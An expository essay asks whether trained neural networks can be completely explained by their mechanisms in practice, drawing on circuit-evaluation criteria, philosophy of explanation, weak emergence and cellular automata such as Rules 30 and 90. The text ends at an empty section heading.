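# Whether large neural networks can be completely explained by their mechanisms in practice

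## What would a complete mechanistic explanation of a network be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers until the network does well on example data. Engineers write the training code but not the finished program, whose parameters can number in the billions. Anyone who has the parameters can read every one of them and repeat the network's arithmetic exactly. In that sense a network has no hidden parts, and its behaviour is reducible in principle, meaning that the lower-level facts fix it entirely, whether or not anyone can carry out the derivation. This does not guarantee that anyone can explain the behaviour in full, which depends a good deal on what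 a full explanation would have to contain.

### The parts of a network

A network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by some of the parameters (the weights), adds others (the biases), and usually applies a simple nonlinear step to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass. The parameters are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

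A hand-built network with two inputs, a and b, and two internal units is small enough to follow on paper. One unit computes h₁ = max(0, a + b), the other computes h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Its nine parameters are six weights and three biases, and two of the biases are zero.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
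| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose each input is either off (0) or on (1). Then h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ responds only when both are on, and subtracting h₂ twice cancels the count in that case. The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. This is a mechanistic explanation, an account of a system's behaviour in terms of its parts, what each does and how they interact. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the idea to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. They stress that such explanations support intervention. Someone who knows what a part does can work out what would happen if the part changed.

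The last column of the table shows a test of that kind. When h₂ is held at zero, the output for two "on" inputs rises from 0 to 2 and the other three outputs stay the same, as the account predicts. Researchers call this knocking out, or ablating, a part. Ablation can support a causal claim that observation alone cannot, because a unit's activation may correlate with the output without contributing to it. The result depends on the replacement value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes zero as an arbitrary choice, because later parts of a network may rely on a unit's usual activation, and uses the removed part's average activation instead. In the toy network, h₂ averages 0.25 over the four on/off inputs, and holding it there changes all four outputs, whereas zero changed only one. A related method, patching, replaces a part's activation with the one it takes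 on a different input.

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. It is a transformer, a type of model that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, blocks called MLPs process each token's stream separately, and both add their results to the streams. At the end, the model turns the last token's stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

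The parts to describe are obvious in the toy network but not in a trained one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several kinds of thing. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction across many neurons.

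The leading hypothesis for why single neurons respond to several unrelated features is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are active at once. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. When two features are active together, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as this is rare.

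A circuit is a part of the network's computation (some heads, neurons or features, and the connections between them) that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers look for a circuit by splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the description, and they start again when the test fails.

### Having, running, predicting and explaining a network

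People may say they know a network when they have its weights, or when they can run it, predict it, or explain it, but a person can meet one of these standards without meeting all the others.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that after training, researchers have a complete description of the network, with every weight and every elementary operation, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They do understand the training code, which can be fewer than 100 lines for an object-recognition network, so they know how the network came about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the point using David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers can see essentially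 everything about a neural network's implementation, but they don't know the algorithm.

Running a network gives its output for one input at a time, so predicting all its behaviour this way would require trying every input. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, observe that there are often far too many possible inputs for that. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this failure, but it was easy to explain and predict once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

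We can often predict what a network will do without being able to explain how it does it. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and stops after "John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 sentences of this type, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. That record is a good reason to expect the model to get the next such sentence right. But it doesn't show how the model chooses the name, so we can't use it to foresee failures on other kinds of sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this sort of trust to trusting an oracle because of its past success rather than the content of what it says.

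Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends. On this view, a prediction tests an explanation if the prediction was derived from the mechanism.

### Complete in what respect

A complete explanation is a mechanistic explanation that leaves no significant part of the behaviour in question unaccounted for. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that behaviour. The earlier account of the toy network, that its output is 1 when exactly one input is on, has no error over the four combinations of on/off inputs and gives every unit a role. But if a is 3 and b is 0, only one input is on and the output is −1. The account therefore covers all of the network's components but not all of its possible inputs. The formula h₁ − 2h₂ would be right for any numbers,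 but anyone with the parameters already had that formula.

Trained networks show the same thing on a larger scale. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some of the attention heads in their account attended to the extra "Mary" in a way that their analysis did not cover. The range of inputs an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that monitoring for a single kind of behaviour might need only a narrow range, while formal verification might need every possible input. They also suggest that some uses need an explanation of only one circuit, while others need an inventory of the whole model's components.

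An account also has to specify which behaviour it covers. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and the rest, about half, goes to other words. A flawless account of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may not explain how it distributes that half.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose the measure of precision. That choice affects how accurate an explanation appears. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model well on average over a task but badly on individual inputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a stricter numerical standard, surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much of a result remains surprising given an explanation.

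Finally, an explanation is meant for someone to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user starts with and on what the user wants to do. Lillicrap and Kording allow that humans may never understand a network trained on a complex task, but that some future machine might. An explanation that only a machine could follow may be complete in every other respect, but whether people could rely on it is a separate question.

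### How researchers test a circuit

The most widely used criteria come from Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary-and-John sentences. They measure performance by F, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model, M, F is 3.56. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, C, of 26 attention heads that together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other.

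Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's performance, F(C), is to the full model's, F(M), when every head outside the circuit is set to its average. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as a thought experiment in the same paper shows. If a model had two identical circuits in parallel, either of which could do the task alone, an account that named only one would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other.

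Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The test removes a set K of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the whole model, then compares F(C∖K) with F(M∖K). The two should stay close for every K. In the thought experiment, if K is the one circuit that the account names, C∖K is empty, but the model still works as before. Something similar happened in GPT-2 when Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output. Performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

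Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some set K of other parts such that removing the part after removing K makes a real difference.

The 26 heads did well on minimality, with each contributing at least 1% of the original score in some setting. The circuit, the most detailed of its day, also did well on completeness when K was chosen at random or was a whole family of heads, but it failed a harder test. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, the researchers searched greedily for bad cases and found sets K with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score. The explanation also covers only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out.

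Later work often uses "completeness" for something weaker. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit counts as complete if knocking it out leaves the model performing about as badly as knocking out everything. This tests only one K, the whole circuit. The test is still useful because, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains, faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, but other components may be able to supply the same performance without it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats this kind of completeness as a test of necessity.

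Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the three criteria to models of three to four billion parameters, though not always in Wang and colleagues' form. Their results depended heavily on the details of the tests. The models had to infer from examples in the prompt which of two arbitrary labels fits a new sentence. Gao and Gao kept the output of a specified set of heads at the final position and replaced the output of all the others there. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the model's preference for the right label collapsed about as far whether they kept the specified heads, a random set, or none, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. When the values came from closely matched prompts, keeping 79 heads in the model Qwen3-4B preserved about 60% of the preference.

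A larger set of 189 of the 1,152 heads did better than the intact model, exceeding its margin of 0.55 nats (units of log-probability) by 0.89 on one kind of label. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers that contain the mechanism. By Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness it is a poor match, because the gap is larger than the margin it should reproduce. The omitted heads push, on balance, against the right answer, and a full account would have to include them. Gao and Gao tested minimality by removing heads one at a time from the intact model, and in Qwen3-4B no single removal reduced the margin by more than 0.14 nats. They did not test whether a head becomes necessary once others are gone, as Wang and colleagues' criterion requires, and they describe populations of heads instead of a minimal list.

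All such scores apply to a particular set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that an automatic search found in GPT-2 using Mary-and-John sentences. On a faithfulness scale where 1 is perfect, a circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones. Because 0.07 is already close to failure, the drop is only weak evidence that good circuits fail to transfer. It does show that a circuit can be named after a broader task than the one its score covers.

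### From a circuit to an explanation

A circuit that passed every test would still be only a list of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must also be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software, prompts and tools around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that predict well. A causal-mechanistic explanation runs step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, and a falsifiable one is open to refutation.

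They derive a stricter kind of faithfulness from this, called explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. For the toy network, the explanation "compare a with b, and output 1 if they differ" would be behaviourally faithful on all four on/off inputs but not explanatorily faithful, because nothing in the network compares a with b.

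The raw weights meet even this standard perfectly, since running them reproduces every activation. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore not enough, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to compress in a way that aids understanding. They assume that the network contains an ideal explanation for researchers to match. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide a network up. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules as nested mechanisms, and that which level matters depends on the purpose. If they are right, completeness is relative to a chosen level, and an account in terms of attention heads might be complete without explaining how the heads themselves work.

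Kästner and Crook have a different worry, about piecemeal explanations. Much of explainable AI follows what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, with a separate method for each question and context. For example, LIME shows which features of an input mattered for a single classification, and another method shows which changes to an input would have reversed a decision. Kästner and Crook accept that this is useful, but object that the answers stay unconnected and do not add up to an account of how the internal structure maps inputs to outputs, which is needed to anticipate behaviour in new situations. They want holistic explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model.

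Their model case is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. One of them then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the account of the curve detectors is right, but weaker evidence that holistic explanation is within reach, because the study as a whole made sense of the first five layers of the network and did not examine the later ones.

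### In principle and in practice

Kästner and Crook grant that an idealised method could in principle produce a holistic explanation, but add that no existing method comes close. The same distinction applies to complete explanations in general. An explanation exists in principle if a being with unlimited time and memory could derive it from the parameters, but it is available in practice only if people or machines with realistic resources can find, check and use it. Whether a network is reducible to its mechanisms does not settle whether a complete explanation is available in practice.

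At least four obstacles could stand in the way of a complete explanation. First, it may be too long to understand. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, so far at least, nothing counts as a meaningful understanding unless it is compact, and they doubt that networks with human-like abilities have compact descriptions. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) replies that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values ought to exist, though it does not guarantee that anyone would find it satisfying. Second, finding a short explanation may take too much computation, as the 67 million subsets of just 26 heads suggest. Third, several explanations may fit equally well, a possibility that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes precise for circuits with little overlap. Fourth, the search may take too much human labour. The curve circuit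 can be described in a few sentences, but to find it researchers had to visualise, label and group the neurons of five layers and then trace their connections back to the input. Kästner and Crook concede that such work may take far more time and effort than the piecemeal methods they criticise.

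## Can a system be reducible in principle and still unexplainable in practice?

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean we can reconstruct everything from those laws. He accepted that living things and ordinary materials obey the same basic laws as the particles inside them. But working up from the particles gets harder as systems become larger and more complex, and he thought that each new level of organisation needs its own concepts and laws.

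The difficulty might be temporary, since the right mathematics may exist but not have been found yet. It is also possible that some large-scale behaviour follows from the small-scale laws only through a derivation so long that it explains very little. Philosophers of science have tried to define this second possibility precisely.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) notes that people expect an emergent phenomenon to be produced by underlying processes and yet be somehow autonomous from them. A tornado consists of air and water molecules but seems to have a behaviour of its own.

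A strongly emergent system would have causal powers that depend on its parts but do not result from any combination of the parts' own powers. Someone who knew every law governing the parts could not derive what the whole system does. Bedau grants that this is logically possible, but he finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving scientific research that relies on it.

Weak emergence is compatible with reduction. Bedau considers a system S made of small parts and a microdynamic D, the rule that determines how the parts change, usually by making each part's next state depend on the parts near it. A macrostate is a large-scale property built entirely out of the states of the parts. Bedau calls a macrostate P weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state and anything that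 later enters from outside or happens by chance. Simulating the system means applying D repeatedly and checking whether P occurs.

"Only" refers to all the derivations that exist, discovered or not. If a shortcut to P exists that nobody has noticed, P is not weakly emergent. Bedau imagines a supercalculator far faster than any person and points out that it would still have to go through every step.

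His main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which all the cells of a grid update together by the same local rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. In a vertical strip of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, while the dead cells to its left and right have three each and come alive. The strip is now horizontal, and the same reasoning shows that the next step will make it vertical again. We can therefore work out its state at step one thousand without a simulation.

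The R pentomino, a pattern of only five connected cells, is much harder to predict. It spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. After 1,103 steps it settles down, and apart from the escaped gliders, what remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern grows forever is to run it, so he counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent. He has no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but thinks that experience with such patterns is good enough evidence.

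In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau compares the Game of Life with a trivial automaton in which every cell comes alive at the first step, whatever the starting grid. Both consist only of cells and a local rule, so they are equally reducible. But only Life has weakly emergent properties, because the other automaton's future is obvious without running it. Weak emergence therefore depends on how hard it is to derive a system's behavior from its rules, and a completely mechanical system can have it.

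### A shortcut for Rule 90, and none for Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can compute its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. Wolfram developed the idea by studying very simple automata, each a single row of cells in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Each cell is either on or off, so three cells have eight possible combinations. A rule assigns a next state to each combination, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

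Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Under Rule 30, a cell is on at the next step in either of two cases: its left neighbour is on while the cell itself and its right neighbour are both off, or its left neighbour is off while at least one of the other two is on. Starting from a single cell that is on, the rules produce these rows:

| Step | Binomial coefficients | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
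|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

The numbers in the second column come from Pascal's triangle, where each entry is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only whether the result is odd or even. Its rows are therefore the rows of Pascal's triangle with odd numbers written as 1, even numbers as 0, and an extra 0 between neighbours. If x is a cell's distance to the right of the starting cell, its state at step t is

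C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. The cell is off if t + x is odd or if x lies further than t from the start.

The cell 48,576 places to the right at step 1,000,000 has (t + x)/2 = 524,288, so it is on exactly when C(1,000,000, 524,288) is odd. That number has about 300,000 digits, but a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas shows whether it is odd without calculating it. The theorem states that C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, and 524,288 is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. The single 1 has a match, so the cell is on. Two places further right, k is 524,289, which ends in a 1 where n ends in a 0, so that cell is off. Simulating the whole pattern up to this step would take about a trillion cell updates,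 whereas the shortcut only requires comparing two 20-digit strings.

Rule 90 also has a shortcut when it starts from a random row. Because the rule only adds and keeps the remainder, the contributions of separate starting cells add up. At step 1,000,000, each cell depends on exactly 128 of the starting cells and is on if an odd number of them were on. Yet the patterns look random. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes: those that become uniform, those that become periodic, those that look random, and those that mix order with randomness. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, reports Wolfram's claim that automata in the last two classes have no shortcuts, but uses Rule 90, which has one, as the example of a random-looking automaton. So a disordered appearance is poor evidence that a system is irreducible.

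Nobody had a comparable shortcut for Rule 30 when Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, asked for proofs about its central column, the successive states of the cell where the pattern starts. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram had run the rule and knew that the column does not become periodic in its first billion steps, but he did not know whether it ever does. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces 30000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists the three problems, each worth $10,000: whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether 1s and 0s occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. There have been no prominent reports of a solution since, though one may exist.

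The last problem comes closest to asking whether Rule 30 is irreducible, but it sets a modest standard. Simulating the rule to step n takes a number of updates that grows with n², and even if the answer is yes, there could be a method that is a million times faster than simulation at step one million. Rule 30 may well be irreducible, but it is considered an example of irreducibility mainly because no one has found a shortcut.

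### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that being irreducible doesn't make a system unpredictable in the ordinary sense, and supports this by going through what "irreducible" could mean.

It could mean that the system is subject to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. His result applies to any automaton that can carry out all possible computations when given the right starting pattern, including Life and Rule 110, another of Wolfram's 256. So no general method can determine whether an arbitrary Life pattern will settle down. People can still work out particular cases, and even large families of cases, as with the three-cell strip.

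Irreducibility could instead mean that no algorithm is more efficient than the system itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates efficiency with the task of counting bacteria that double every generation. For n generations, adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, doubling the total takes n steps, and computing 2ⁿ by repeated squaring takes roughly log n. Computer scientists rank algorithms by how fast the work grows as n increases, and ignore constant factors. An algorithm could therefore have the same rank as the original process and still run a thousand times faster. A better rank guarantees an advantage only as n tends to infinity.

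On another reading, predicting the system is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known exact method runs in a manageable time as the problem grows. The classic example is finding the shortest route that visits many towns. People routinely handle such problems by accepting a good route instead of the best one.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. No science meets those standards, and forecasters don't expect to. They grade predictions, for example with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always wrong with full confidence scores 2. If two forecasters are each right about six of ten days, but one is always 60% confident and the other 90%, they score 0.48 and 0.66.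 The more cautious forecaster is more useful, though both are far from perfect.

He then presents a dilemma for anyone who defines emergence by irreducibility. If "unpredictable" means "not perfectly predictable", every natural system is emergent and the term is trivial. If it means anything weaker, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability.

This argument is convincing for weather and pinball machines, where measurements are never exact, but less so for automata. Nothing in Rule 90 needs measuring, and the example of its cells at step one million shows that it is sometimes reasonable to want a perfect prediction of a distant state. A prediction of a single cell, which must be either on or off, also can't be nearly right. So whether a system has an exact shortcut matters, at least for systems that consist of exact steps. Even if irreducibility leaves room for approximate prediction,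 someone still has to find an approximation that is good enough, and a given system may not have one.

### What counts as a simulation, and as a pattern

Bedau's definition also has problems. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Baker's reading of it, on which deriving something by simulation means applying the update rule one time step at a time. Strictly speaking, nobody could establish the fate of the R pentomino that way, because the claim that it never grows again covers infinitely many steps and a simulation covers only the first 1,103. After that, one has to recognise that the remaining patterns stay put, blink or glide away, and prove that they will continue to do so. Even in the first 1,103 steps, nobody applies the rule to every cell. The grid is infinite, and anyone running Life ignores the empty regions because a dead cell with no living neighbours stays dead.

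If small shortcuts like these are allowed, it is unclear how large a shortcut can be before the derivation stops being a simulation. The answer also depends on what one takes the parts and the time steps to be. For Life the choice is obvious, but a model of a market could have investors as its parts, and a model of one investor could have neurons. Bedau accepts that the choice of levels depends on context and that derivability without simulation comes in degrees. This seems right, although it gives up the sharp boundary that the definition appeared to draw. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that the degree is hard to measure. He discusses Paul Hovda, who tried to measure it by counting the computation needed to derive a phenomenon and found that the count depends on the formal language used to describe the system.

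Berenstain objects instead that Bedau's definition of weak emergence is too broad. A cellular automaton can go from one random arrangement of cells to another, and simulation may be the only way to derive the later arrangement. In that case the later arrangement is weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, though it contains no pattern that anyone would want to explain. Berenstain proposes also requiring the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a complete description shorter than a list of every cell's state.

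Berenstain's example is a picture on a 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells. Recording whether each cell is black takes 144 bits. She says that listing only the black cells takes 29 bits, but this is a miscount, because specifying one position among 144 takes about seven bits, so 28 positions take about 200. It is more efficient to number all the possible ways of placing 28 black cells and give the number of the right one. This takes about 99 bits, plus a few more to say that there are 28 black cells, so the picture is compressible, but by less than she says.

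A more serious difficulty is that the condition does not exclude the output of Rule 30, however random it looks. Berenstain measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing described. By this measure, the first billion cells of Rule 30's central column are extremely compressible, because a program of a few lines can print them. So is anything else that a simple rule produces from a simple starting state in a number of steps that is easy to write down. The condition does exclude states whose disorder comes from a long random starting pattern.

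A complete description of a system can be very short and still take an enormous amount of work to unpack. The cellular automaton Rule 30 fully explains how every cell in its center column comes about, but working out whether the cell at step one trillion is on still takes a great deal of computation. Rule 90 is about as short, and people can work out its distant steps with far less computation because of a theorem about binomial coefficients, which is not part of the rule.

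### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining is another way to get past irreducibility. It replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still follows its own rules. For an automaton, this means dividing the row into blocks, replacing each block with a single new cell and looking for a rule that the new cells obey. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics*, a 2008 review, explains the requirement the new rule must meet.

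According to the review, coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining its output.

Rule 90 is simple enough to check by hand. Over two steps, a cell's own state cancels out, so the cell ends up on if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was on at the start. If we divide the row into pairs, keep only the left cell of each pair, and look only at every second step, the remaining cells also obey Rule 90. In the table above, keeping every second cell turns the row for step 2, 10001, into 101, which is the row for step 1, and turns the row for step 4 into the row for step 2. The remaining half of the cells is therefore enough to predict their own states exactly at every second step.

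In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed coarse-grained versions of automata in all four of Wolfram's classes. At least one of the original automata was irreducible and could carry out any computation. The coarse-grained versions reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the originals without following the small-scale details, and some are predictable where the originals are not. Rule 110, for instance, becomes a much simpler system.

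How much this helps depends on what the coarse description keeps. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions that Rule 110 can be coarse-grained into Rule 0, which switches every cell off. Rule 0 is trivial to predict, but after the first step we learn only that certain blocks of cells no longer occur. A coarse-graining can be exact and easy to predict because it discards whatever was interesting. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results also concern particular automata. They refute the claim that an irreducible system must be unpredictable at every scale, but they do not show that every irreducible system has a useful coarse description.

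### Explaining the large scale

People can predict a large-scale pattern without being able to explain it. Bedau illustrates this with two variants of the Game of Life. In 3-3 Life, a living cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive, and every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few patterns that stay still or blink. In 2-2 Life, cells come alive or survive with exactly two living neighbours, and almost every starting pattern spreads forever in a disordered mass. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict the general outcome of the next, but finding out exactly which cells will be alive still takes a simulation.

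Bedau says that people learn these laws by observation rather than by deriving them from the update rule. The laws are not mechanistic explanations, because they don't explain how the cells produce the outcome.

His example of a traffic jam comes closer to one. A transit strike puts more cars on the road, traffic density passes a critical level, and everyone is late for work. One could in principle explain this by following every car, but that would obscure the fact that different cars would have caused the same jam. Density is a better explanation because it identifies what made the difference. It is also clear how density causes a jam, since cars block one another. Bedau makes a similar claim for the glider gun, a Life pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals. He points out that different cells would have produced the same stream, as long as they still formed a gun of that kind.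 This is a weaker case because a pattern only counts as a gun if it produces such a stream, whereas traffic density can be measured without knowing whether there is a jam.

Bedau contrasts the glider gun with a messy pattern that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation of that stream is the combined history of the individual cells. Some large-scale behaviour may be like this, with no simpler explanation at any level. He admits that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how it works. Such a derivation shows that the behaviour had to happen, but may not help people understand why.

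*Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) argues that emergence can be a matter of how hard something is to derive or understand and still be a fact about the system, not just about people. Bedau considers the objections that real emergence would need irreducible causal powers, that calling something emergent merely reflects ignorance of a simpler explanation, and that complexity is relative to human abilities. He replies that in weak emergence the explanation has to "crawl the causal web", following the local interactions one after another, because of how the causes themselves are connected. On this view, weak emergence is a complex pattern in the system's causal structure that would exist even if nobody observed it.

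He seems to be right about derivation. Whether Rule 30 has a shortcut is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks it. But explanation depends partly on what someone wants it for. Bedau allows for this in a note on simple models, where he observes that some simulations aim to explain only robust global patterns, and can succeed because most of a system's details don't affect those patterns. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods leaves out nearly everything about real neighbourhoods, but its assumption that people know their neighbours' social class and prefer to live near their own is enough to produce segregation across a whole area.

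A system can therefore be reducible in principle even if people cannot predict its every detail exactly, and they may still be able to find and use explanations of some of its large-scale properties. Irreducibility alone does not determine which properties those are, or whether they include the ones that matter. A trained neural network's behaviour may not be irreducible in this sense, since running the network once takes a fixed and fairly modest number of steps.

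## Are neural networks systems of that kind?

Large neural networks have enormous numbers of interacting parts, so it seems natural to class them with the weather, ecosystems and brains, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott do in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that today's AI models are complex systems, which scientists cannot easily reduce to simple mechanisms, so researchers should begin with a network's higher-level properties instead of building up from its neurons and circuits. They add that a paragraph is unlikely to capture a model that fills terabytes, and that the methods tried so far have disappointed, but the argument from complexity doesn't depend on either point.

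### Do complex systems resist explanation from below?

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and that few psychologists try to explain behaviour by measuring each neuron's contribution. These examples show that scientists rarely start at the lowest level available, not that they do without mechanisms. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* mentions L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. This explanation is mechanistic even though it doesn't refer to atoms or individual neurons, and it accounts for one effect in the brain although nobody understands the brain as a whole.

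Interpretability researchers also start above the lowest level of a network, which is a single multiplication or addition. A feature or an attention head involves thousands of these operations. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. A feature in a mechanistic account is often the same sort of pattern. The main difference is that representation engineering can succeed without explaining how earlier parts of the network produce the pattern or how later parts use it.

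Weather also has the advantage that temperature and pressure follow simple laws, because they average over a vast number of nearly interchangeable molecules. *The limited upside of interpretability* (Park, 2022) quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who think most ecosystems are different. An ecosystem has too many organisms to follow one by one, but local interactions matter too much for averages to be fully reliable. The overall mix of species in a forest may be roughly predictable even when nobody can predict which tree will fill a particular gap.

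A trained network could well be like the forest. Training gives each neuron its own weights, so neurons are not interchangeable the way molecules are. In that case, analysing the network through its parts would be hard, but so would finding reliable higher-level laws, and complexity alone would not favour either approach.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks with people, who often cannot explain their own choices. A driver may not know why she picked one parking space over the next, because countless small factors influenced her without her noticing. But she is relying on introspection, so her failure tells us little about what an investigator could learn with a complete record of her brain and the ability to rerun the decision with one influence removed.

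### Two meanings of emergence

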